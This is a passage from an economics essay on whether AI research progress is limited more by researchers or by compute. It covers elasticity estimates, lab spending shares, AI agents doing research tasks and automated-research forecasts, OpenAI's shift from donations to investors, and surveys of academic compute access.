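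Using the formula above, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. In a second version, they replaced compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the scale of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

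The second version counts experiments as

*E* = *x* × *K*/*T*

where *T* is the compute used for training, and *x* is how many times smaller an experiment can be while still predicting what happens at full size. If *T* grows tenfold, a laboratory needs ten times as much research compute to run the same number of experiments.

The two results differ because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a computation falls to a tenth, and the largest models come to need 1,000 times as much computation. An experiment of that size then costs 100 times as much as before. Suppose also that a laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If price is measured per computation, the laboratory is buying more of something that has become cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace researchers. If price is measured per experiment,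 the same spending goes to something that has become more expensive, which suggests that the laboratory cannot do without compute.

It is hard to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first were correct, allowing for the size of the largest models should not change the estimate. It does, which counts against the first version's estimate of 2.58. But they calculated research compute as a fixed fraction of training compute, so once they allow for training compute, only headcount can vary. The second result therefore shows only that headcounts hardly responded to relative prices. It also assumes that the number of large experiments per laboratory never changed, which they acknowledge is a weakness.

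An error in the assumed fraction of a third would not matter if the true fraction stayed constant, because on a logarithmic scale the error would shift the line without changing its slope. A fraction that changed over time could distort both results.

The fraction depends on what counts as training. According to Epoch AI, the press reports behind it put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the second figure spread over several years in the accounts. But Denain and Wu estimate that only about $500 million went to final training runs, so most of the "training" spending must have gone to something else, such as experiments or models that OpenAI never released. If all of that counted as research, research compute would be about nine times final training compute. Nobody outside the companies knows what the ratio was in 2016.

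When Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation with different data and methods, σ stayed between −0.77 and 0.13. Their first estimate, 2.58, also changed when they varied the method. It rose to 2.77 when they used local wage levels in case a third factor was driving both prices and purchases. It fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would make researchers and compute complements, while the other three values would make them substitutes. The first calculation is better treated as evidence that σ is around 1 or higher, not as a measurement of 2.58.

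Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that the best test would be for a laboratory to give its teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, though AI systems could replace some of the people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

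Such a survey could detect a σ near zero but might do little more. With equal weights, doubling compute alone would raise research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58 and by 41% if it is 1, a difference too small to detect from managers' guesses. Asking about ten times the compute would separate the two values better, because research effort would be 4.6 times as high in the first case and 3.2 times as high in the second. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still said only that experimental compute "could be a strong complement" to research labour.

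### Whether small experiments scale

Much of this disagreement is about the value of *x*. If an experiment a thousandth of the size predicts the full-scale result, a test costing about $41,000 can replace the month on 10,000 chips that would cost about $41 million. Researchers who design such tests well save their laboratory a lot of compute.

There is good evidence that some results from small models carry over to large ones. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relations between the compute used to train a model and its performance. Douglas and Verstyuk describe controlled experiments that study these laws on particular tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Epoch AI in which general capability also rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. A laboratory can therefore train a series of small models and extrapolate from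 their results to estimate how a large one will perform.

A scaling law describes how one method improves as it is scaled up. To choose between two methods, a laboratory also has to know whether their ranking changes with scale. A method that does slightly worse on a small machine may do much better on a large one, and a researcher who tests it only at one small size will discard it. Tests at several sizes may show the gap closing, but only if it closes gradually.

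A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave two examples of methods that seem to need large models. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, may work only when the networks are large. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. The researcher thought laboratories could partly avoid this problem by finding the smallest size at which a test is still informative.

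Measurements of past progress also suggest that better methods save more compute at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Better methods reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models. Over five years, these rates compound to savings of about 8-fold and 98-fold. A group that could only test methods on small machines would have measured less than a tenth of the gain available to the largest laboratories.

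Despite that finding, the group might still have discovered the methods by noticing that their advantage grew with size and correctly predicting the rest. But it would have had less reason to pursue them and no way to check the prediction. Small machines are probably good enough to generate and screen many ideas, but choosing which ones to build into a large model still requires large experiments.

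### What five AI researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. Labour would increase 900-fold, while the compute for experiments and training would grow only at its usual pace. Although the copies are AI systems, the exercise is also useful for thinking about human researchers because it increases labour without changing the growth of compute.

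Most of the five named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting for machines, so more labour would not speed up the work enormously. Their estimates of the effect on the whole field still varied widely.

| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace | Time needed with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months |
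| 3 | 60 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years |

Forethought summarises the answers as a pace 2 to 20 times faster. With equal weights, a 900-fold increase in labour would raise research effort about 300 times if σ is 2.58, 30 times if it is 1, and not at all if it is near 0. If progress were proportional to research effort, that range would fit a σ between about 0.5 and 0.93. People and compute would then be complements, though much weaker ones than in Whitfill and Wu's second result.

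Other assumptions would give a different value. If compute had three-quarters of the weight, a σ of 1 would imply a pace 5.5 times faster, well inside the range. Even strong substitution could fit if the copies duplicated much of each other's work, because with λ at 0.5 the 300-fold increase in effort would make progress only about 17 times faster. The interviews are harder to reconcile with a σ near zero, in which case labour could help only by getting more information out of each computation.

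Several researchers expected that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project, but they disagreed about how much. One expected it to go 5% faster, another 15 to 20% faster, and a third ten times faster. Estimates of the speed-up from avoiding every bug ranged from 5% to fivefold. Bugs here could include a well-written experiment that answers the wrong question, which uses as much compute as a useful one.

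The answers also differed by type of work. Small experiments are usually limited by the time it takes to write the code, so more labour would allow many more of them. Extra labour would help large experiments less, because researchers have already removed most of the bugs at a smaller scale. One interviewee thought that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, was limited more by talent than by compute. A single σ for the whole laboratory averages over these differences.

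Five people are a very small sample, and Forethought found them through its own contacts. It considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They were guessing about a situation nobody had experienced, so their agreement that compute would be the main constraint deserves more weight than their numerical estimates.

### What published models suggest

Another way to estimate the formula is to compare many published models. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, collected data on 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021 that classified images or located objects in them. They measured how much each model improved on the earlier models researchers then used for comparison. To estimate each team's skill, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's citations and journal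 quality from its authors' records.

When they combined the two tasks, 10% more compute was associated with about 1.5% faster progress, and 10% more of their measure of human skill with nearly 3% faster progress. Doubling both would speed up progress by 34 to 39%. On these figures, a research group that wanted the most progress for its money would spend 29% to 44% of its budget on compute, depending on the task and the estimation method. Their estimates of σ were close to 1, and slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

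Besiroglu and colleagues had more evidence than Whitfill and Wu, but on a somewhat different question. They counted the compute used to train each published model and left out the failed attempts before it. Their data therefore show how a skilled team and a large training run combine in a successful paper, but not whether a laboratory could run fewer experiments if it hired better people. Their method for estimating σ also relies on an approximation that is most accurate when σ is close to 1. The data end in 2021, before laboratories began spending billions of dollars a year on experiments.

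### How laboratories divide their money

A laboratory's budget gives evidence of how much researchers and computers each contribute to its research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company minimises its costs, the share of spending that goes to an input equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. If 60% of the research budget goes to compute, for example, 1% more compute should add about 0.6% to research effort. If the company misjudges how to divide its budget, the share still indicates what its managers believe the elasticity to be.

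When chips are scarce, a laboratory may not be able to buy as many as it wants at the going price. It then spends less on chips than it would like, so their share of its budget understates what another chip would be worth to it.

The most complete recent accounts come from MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in January 2026. The table combines Epoch AI's breakdown of their 2025 spending with Denain and Wu's estimates for final training runs. It excludes the cost of serving customers.

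| Share of spending on staff and research compute | Staff | Experiments and other research compute | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 25% | 58% | 17% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 28% | 63% | 9% |

The shares are approximate because the staff figures cover whole payrolls and the estimates for final training runs cover slightly different months. Z.ai's compute figure also leaves out machines the company owns.

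Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's larger share for final runs seems to fit this, but much of that share comes from an uncertain estimate for one video model. Without the company's video models, final runs would take about 12% of its research compute, similar to the shares at Z.ai and OpenAI. Denain and Wu also note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Experiments therefore account for a smaller share of actual computation than of spending, and better-organised researchers could recover some of the lost computation.

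Anthropic is much larger and divides its spending in a broadly similar way. It spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. Tom's Hardware attributes $5.93 billion or more of compute spending to training, research and internal use. If all of that belongs to the research and development total, compute took at least 61% of it, leaving at most 39% for staff and everything else. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

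Estimates based on press reports can be badly wrong about staff costs. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's compute costs for the year at $6.8 billion and all other expenses at $2.9 billion. The company's prospectus later showed $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The compute estimate was close, but other expenses were $5.3 billion, nearly twice the estimate. Part of the gap may come from how the two sources define expenses.

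In principle, changes in these shares could help to measure σ. If σ is 1, the split of spending between people and compute stays the same when their relative prices change, but at any other value it shifts. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic's research and development spending rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and so did the compute spending within it, so compute's share stayed roughly constant. A σ of 1 would produce that result, but pay and chip rents were both rising over that year, and if their ratio hardly changed, the share would have stayed constant at any σ.

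For now, the accounts are more useful for estimating γ, the weight on compute, which can matter as much as σ. The lowest estimate is Douglas and Verstyuk's 0.20 for American research organisations in general. They use it to explain why AI papers and patents doubled only once for every five doublings of computing resources. The computer-vision estimates range from 0.29 to 0.44, and spending at the two Chinese companies suggests a little under 0.75.

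If σ is 1 and a laboratory loses 90% of its compute, its research effort falls to 63% of its former level with a compute weight of 0.20, to between 36% and 51% with the computer-vision weights, and to 18% with a weight of 0.75. A laboratory that already spends most of its research budget on machines would lose much more research effort from a shortage of them than the long-run averages for American research suggest.

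## When AI systems do part of the researchers' work

Until recently, a laboratory that wanted more research labour had to hire people. In 2026 it can also run more copies of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps without instructions for each one. Agents can write code, start experiments and read the results. They need chips but no salary, so part of a laboratory's spending shifts from researchers to computing power.

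### Labour by the chip-hour

Karthik Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts AI labour in researcher-equivalents. Suppose a laboratory employs *L* researchers and runs agents on *Z* chips, and each chip does as much research work as *ν* (the Greek letter nu) researchers. On tasks that agents can do, its effective labour is

*L* + *νZ*

If an agent that matches a human researcher needs ten chips, *ν* is 0.1, and 1,000 chips add the equivalent of 100 researchers. Those chips come out of the same stock as all the others:

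total chips = experiments + final training + customers + *Z*

Laboratories can move chips between uses within days. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its newest models, the Astra family, for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training and experiments on those models fell by 59%. Researchers assigned enough extra chips to other models to offset about 85% of the drop, according to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Chips that run agents could therefore run another team's experiments instead.

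The formula for research effort gives a rough idea of how many chips should go to agents. The table shows which split of chips between experiments and agents produces the most research in a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 50,000 chips. Here σ is 1 and the weight on compute is 0.6, close to compute's share of Anthropic's research spending.

| Chips needed per AI researcher | Chips for experiments | AI researchers | Research effort | Effort lost if chips fall by 10% |
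|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI researchers available | 50,000 | 0 | × 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 36,000 | 1,400 | × 1.17 | 8% |
| 1 | 30,600 | 19,400 | × 2.5 | 10% |

In the last row, the laboratory has 20 times as much labour as it started with, but only 2.5 times the research effort. Each researcher, human or AI, has 1.5 chips for experiments, compared with 50 before. The laboratory also depends more on its chips, because they now run the experiments and supply most of the labour. These results assume that agents can do everything a researcher does, which was not yet true in late 2026.

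### What OpenAI's agents could do

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures depend partly on which tasks the staff chose to delegate. If researchers learned which tasks suited the agents, the success rate could have risen without any improvement in the models.

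The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and answering technical questions (72%). They succeeded less often at launching training runs (35%), building environments for training and testing models (29%), and writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%). People still have to check the results closely, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

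Most of the ideas still came from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports what researchers told OpenAI about two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said their idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

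OpenAI sells these agents, so it has an interest in good results. But Epoch AI, which doesn't sell them, found a similar pattern when it gave AI models tasks from its own research. According to a summary in its *AI adoption and use*, the models were reliable on well-defined tasks but failed at the more open-ended parts.

### What the agents cost

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the list prices that outside customers pay. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, while a typical researcher at a frontier laboratory is paid around $1 million a year.

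The average must have been higher than the median. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used about $23,000 a day or more, and another 40% used at least $2,400. Even if everyone else used nothing, the average would be about $3,260 a day, or $815,000 a year.

OpenAI's own costs differ from these figures, as The Rundown AI pointed out about the September ones. If OpenAI earned as much per dollar of computing as Anthropic did from paying customers in the first half of 2026, $600,000 of use at list prices would cost it less than $90,000 to provide. When chips are scarce, though, $600,000 is closer to the sales OpenAI gives up by using them itself.

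OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its compute, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

If a team of five researchers would give up two members to keep its AI agents, the agents are worth two researchers to the team. If the agents cost $600,000 a year for each of the three who remain, the total is $1.8 million a year, or $900,000 for each researcher replaced. AI labour therefore cost about as much as human labour at list prices, and probably much less at OpenAI's own costs.

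This calculation also shows that agents run for much longer than the working time they replace. OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher on each calendar day. If they did the work of two-thirds of a person, it took more than eight agent-days to replace one day of a colleague's work. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the survey asked about a hypothetical choice and people may misjudge how much their colleagues contribute.

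The staff's two answers also give an estimate of γ, the weight on compute. If σ is 1 and the two sacrifices are equally painful, then 0.7^γ = 0.6^(1−γ), so γ is about 0.59. That is between the estimates from computer vision and those from the Chinese companies' accounts.

Median spending had grown quickly, from about $600 a day in mid-August to $1,500 in September. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found the same pace in OpenAI's earlier data. Three more doublings after October would bring the median to $19,200 a day, or $4.8 million a year at list prices, several times what a typical researcher earns. Growth at that rate cannot last long unless the agents become much more useful or much cheaper to run.

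### Getting more from each experiment

Extra labour does little for a laboratory that is short of chips, unless it helps the laboratory learn more from each experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI models can provide that help. They gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile requests. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip.

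Twenty-four human experts, many from leading laboratories and universities, also worked on the problems, with the same coding agent and the same limits as the models. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the standard. If an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and about every three months after that, but the quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

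Jaffe and Sherburn ran experiments one after another on a single chip, so their efficiency of 2.3 measures time saved on the same hardware. It does not mean that a laboratory could give up more than half of its chips, because a laboratory with thousands of chips runs many experiments at once and learns less from each before starting the next.

Their problems could also be scored quickly and accurately, which is often not true of real research. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. They also did not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

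None of the 540 classified model solutions contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the human solutions. Most people and the better models combined published methods, so these problems may not have required invention. The result is therefore not clear evidence of a limit on AI researchers.

The costs differed far more than the results. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average expert run cost $9,123. The chip used for experiments, which the study priced at $2.50 an hour, accounted for at most $100 of either figure. Nearly all the rest was for the expert's labour or, in the model's runs, the computing that replaced it.

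Laboratories can also spend more on agents to save on experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, which raised its efficiency by a factor of about 1.4 and its total cost by 53%. On their figures, the extra thinking cost roughly $140 and saved 11 hours of chip time, worth about $28. In an experiment that used 100 chips at once, saving the same 11 hours would be worth about $2,800. However, the efficiency gain is uncertain, and the data are also consistent with no gain.

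### When labour stops being scarce

Tadepalli models AI research as many kinds of task. Agents can do a share *α* of them, and people have to do the rest. More of one kind of task makes up only partly for less of another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, written *s* here to keep it apart from the σ between researchers and compute, is 0.61 in the main calculation. If *X* is the agents' labour (*νZ*), research output is

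*R* = [*α*^(1/*s*) × *X*^((*s*−1)/*s*) + (1 − *α*)^(1/*s*) × *L*^((*s*−1)/*s*)]^(*s*/(*s*−1))

This holds until *α* reaches *X*/(*L* + *X*). Beyond that point there are too few agents for all the tasks they could do, so people return to some of them and output is *L* + *X*. The table applies the formula to different amounts of AI labour. Output without any AI is 1.

| Share of tasks agents can do | AI labour equal to human labour | 10 times human labour | 100 times human labour | Unlimited |
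|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 11 | 68 | 370 |

When agents can do only a quarter of the tasks, a laboratory gains almost nothing by running more agents, because it lacks the people to do the rest. If agents can do 90%, output rises almost in proportion to their labour until there are very many of them. Human labour is then largely no longer scarce, and the laboratory is short of chips to run agents instead. OpenAI's 46% does not show where the company falls in this table, because its researchers chose which tasks to hand over.

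Tadepalli then asks whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with a fixed number of researchers and chips. Ideas get harder to find, so each round of improvement takes more research than the last. Progress can still accelerate, but only if each doubling of the total amount of research more than doubles both the AI labour a chip provides and the limit on output set by the tasks that only people can do. The estimate for the limit on output is 3.45 doublings, but the estimate for AI labour per chip is only 1.07, and both ranges of uncertainty extend well below 1.

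Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The amount of work per chip was the tighter limit in 80% of them. Published estimates of how fast that amount is increasing differ by a factor of ten. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest increase, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The model counts only the chips that run agents. It leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so it could easily overestimate what a laboratory can do with a fixed stock of chips.

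Cunningham and colleagues include these shortages, along with shortages of people, data and chips for running agents. They describe a loop in which better models do more research, which improves the algorithms used to produce the next models. They calculate the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its steps, so one weak step can slow the whole loop. Progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, makes research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising.

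The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of the loop in 2026, while Tadepalli describes where present trends would eventually lead. Jaffe and Sherburn took a third approach and put their own trend into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model. This raised the model's probability that better choice of experiments alone would produce runaway progress from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on one chip carries over to laboratories with many thousands of chips.

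In the second loop of Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI systems bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better systems. This already happens within individual companies. It is slower than the first loop, which works through software improvements, but it can relieve the shortages that would otherwise stop that loop.

### Cheaper research or a bigger equipment bill

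Cheap AI labour could stop salaries from limiting the pace of research. A laboratory with spare chips can start another hundred agents the same day, without driving up pay or hiring researchers away from a rival. Small groups also benefit, because anyone can rent a published model. A university team that cannot pay a frontier researcher's salary can afford a $282 run, at least on problems that fit on one chip.

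Any money that AI saves on researchers' salaries may go to chips, which would favour whoever can buy the most. At list prices, using AI for a year as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher does costs about 12 times a postdoctoral researcher's pay. The laboratories that make the models pay only their own costs and can use new versions before anyone else. In an OpenAI survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Outsiders could not use that newest model until OpenAI released it.

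Researchers' salaries may not fall when AI agents take over some of their work. As long as agents leave some tasks to people, those tasks limit the pace of the research, and the few people who do them well become more valuable. A researcher with good ideas can test more of them with 20 agents than alone, which gives rival laboratories a reason to bid even higher. Researchers who mainly do tasks that agents already do well are in a weaker position.

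OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. The savings from replacing a researcher with an agent depend on the size of the experiment. In the TasteVal runs, labour was nearly the whole cost of an expert's attempt, so replacing the expert made the research about 30 times cheaper. The $41 million experiment on 10,000 chips costs about the same whether a person or an agent designs it, unless the agent finds a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

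## Who gets the money: companies, universities and less popular approaches

Few organisations can pay $41 million for one experiment. Donors, investors and governments each want something different for their money, so the source of a laboratory's funding affects what it can study. OpenAI raised money first from donors, then from investors and customers, and left an unusually detailed record of the change.

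### From donations to investors

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. OpenAI (2024) recounts in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk, another co-founder, told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever others did not give. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

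American non-profits have to publish their tax returns. The table takes yearly totals from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The details of the 2016 and 2018 returns come from Siviq, with those for 2018 in *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*.

| Year | Donations | Total spending | Pay and benefits | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $7.1 million | $2.3 million |
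| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $15.8 million | At most $12.9 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $15.4 million | $30.6 million |

In 2016 OpenAI paid two researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Ian Goodfellow, $2.7 million between them, more than the whole organisation spent on cloud computing. By 2018, before OpenAI had any investors, its cloud bill was 13 times as high, while its pay bill had about doubled. Cloud computing's share of the two bills combined rose from a quarter to two-thirds, close to the share of research spending that went to compute at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025 and 2026.

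OpenAI (2024) published many of its founders' emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Musk. In a February 2016 email, Sutskever, then research director, wrote that AI still lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that large clusters of computers helped but mattered less.

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind and attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He said that a large cluster could once run many separate experiments but not a single large one, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to join hundreds of GPUs in a single experiment, 100 times bigger than one machine could run in a similar time. He thought this had made the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed 10 to 100 times bigger. The size of the largest AI experiment, which Moravec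 had complained stayed the same for thirty years, now depended on how many chips a laboratory could afford.

A month later Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs instead of 600, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. Together, those costs equaled about 60% of OpenAI's total spending in 2017. He also wanted to expand the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020, because the number of smart people trying out ideas had become a bottleneck too. He described funding as the biggest factor outside the founders' direct control.

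The same email put the hardware needed for AGI at less than $10 billion and predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. According to OpenAI, Altman later wrote to employees about needing hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, although that included serving users. The founders were poor judges of the total cost.

Researchers were better at judging how much computing their next experiment would need. In June 2017, OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and each experiment on the one-against-one version used more than 1,000 processor cores. Sutskever expected the five-a-side version to need experiments at least ten times larger. OpenAI bought much more computing, and in 2018 its program beat a team of players from the 99.95th percentile. This suggests that researchers can forecast their near-term computing needs, but, as with chess, success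 in a game with clear rules is limited evidence about AGI.

Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was also losing people "pretty much only on comp" (compensation). As a non-profit, OpenAI had no shares to give its staff, so it had to pay researchers in cash from the same donations that paid for computers.

Relying on a few donors also made OpenAI's funding fragile. In late 2017 Musk demanded control of a planned for-profit company and withheld his donations during the negotiations, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and operations. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, with an initial budget of $1 billion, but the staff did not want to work there. The founders also considered selling a cryptocurrency, but Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he wrote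 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

OpenAI could keep operating in the near term, but it could not afford the much larger scale that its founders now thought necessary. Its cash at the end of 2018 would have covered only four or five months at that year's rate of spending, though Altman had just told Musk that it should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth.

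In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit. Returns to investors and staff were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and the non-profit would own anything beyond the cap. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars in the following years on cloud computing, supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people. The company could now give staff equity, which left more cash for machines.

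Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, described even this sum as tiny compared with what OpenAI would need. A Microsoft executive has since testified that the company spent more than $100 billion on the partnership, according to iTnews' *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit*. That is about a thousand times the $97 million that OpenAI received in donations from 2016 to 2018.

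OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it had a legal reason to present the change as unavoidable. The court did not settle the matter, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). But Musk accepts in his own court filing, quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, that the founders worried in 2017 that AGI would need more money than charity could provide.

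The new money also affected OpenAI's research. In 2019 OpenAI still described its work as developing new technology, "not commercial products". By 2025 serving customers took about half of its compute. Research still grew in absolute terms, since Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, more than 160 times its whole cloud bill for 2018. It is harder to tell whether the research became narrower. The achievements listed on the 2018 tax return include a robot hand and the Dota program, neither of which had obvious customers.

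### What academics said they lacked

In CSET's 2022 survey, university researchers did not name computing power as their main problem, even though universities have no investors to pay for it.

Gelles and colleagues collected email addresses for 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. They added 3,894 people in industry found through LinkedIn. Their survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, so if they wrote to everyone on both lists, fewer than 2% replied. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities and 29% in industry.

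About 90% of the survey's respondents rated talent, skills or specialised knowledge as very or extremely important to the success of what they considered their most significant project of the previous five years, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because of a shortage of compute, though 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

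Heavy users of compute worried much more than others about getting enough of it, and the academics among them worried most. They also changed their plans more often for lack of compute.

Academics reported spending less on compute than people in industry but using about as many GPU-hours. Their equipment may still have been worse, because an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. Academics were also more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

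Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita, two of the survey's researchers, gave a plausible explanation in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024): academics without much compute had already chosen and settled into subjects that need little of it. One respondent deliberately picked projects that a lack of compute would not block, and saw "several lifetimes worth of projects" in those areas.

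Santos and Hani would count such avoidance as a sign of a shortage, and Hanson noticed the same habit among AI researchers in 1998. The survey is therefore good evidence that compute seldom stopped the projects people had chosen, but much weaker evidence about the projects they never considered.

It also isn't evidence that money was plentiful, because a university group that lacks people usually needs a grant to hire them. When asked what kinds of government help would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. Some explained that they would rather decide for themselves what to buy. Their shortage of talent was at least partly a shortage of funds, unlike the shortage of experienced people at companies that can offer almost any salary.

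### Whether the finding still holds

In a 2022 survey, about 59% of respondents strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the previous decade, but only 40% expected it to do so over the next. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31% for the previous decade to 53% for the next. The frontier laboratories have since invested heavily in compute.

Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use four GPUs, which suggests much poorer access than the GPU-hours in the Georgetown survey. Four GPUs running all year provide about 35,000 chip-hours, enough for about 60 of the small experiments priced earlier. The large experiment would take about 205 years on the same four GPUs.

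The two surveys are compatible because one measured what researchers had and the other asked what had stopped them. A researcher with four GPUs has enough for a project that needs two, but many questions about the most capable models arise only at a scale that four GPUs cannot reach. For people who study how to train such models, compute has probably become a tighter limit since 2022, and rising GPU rental prices in 2026 tightened it further for anyone with a fixed grant. For the rest of academic AI, the Georgetown finding may well still be true. Only a new survey with the same questions could show how many people are now in each group.

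### Researchers who leave

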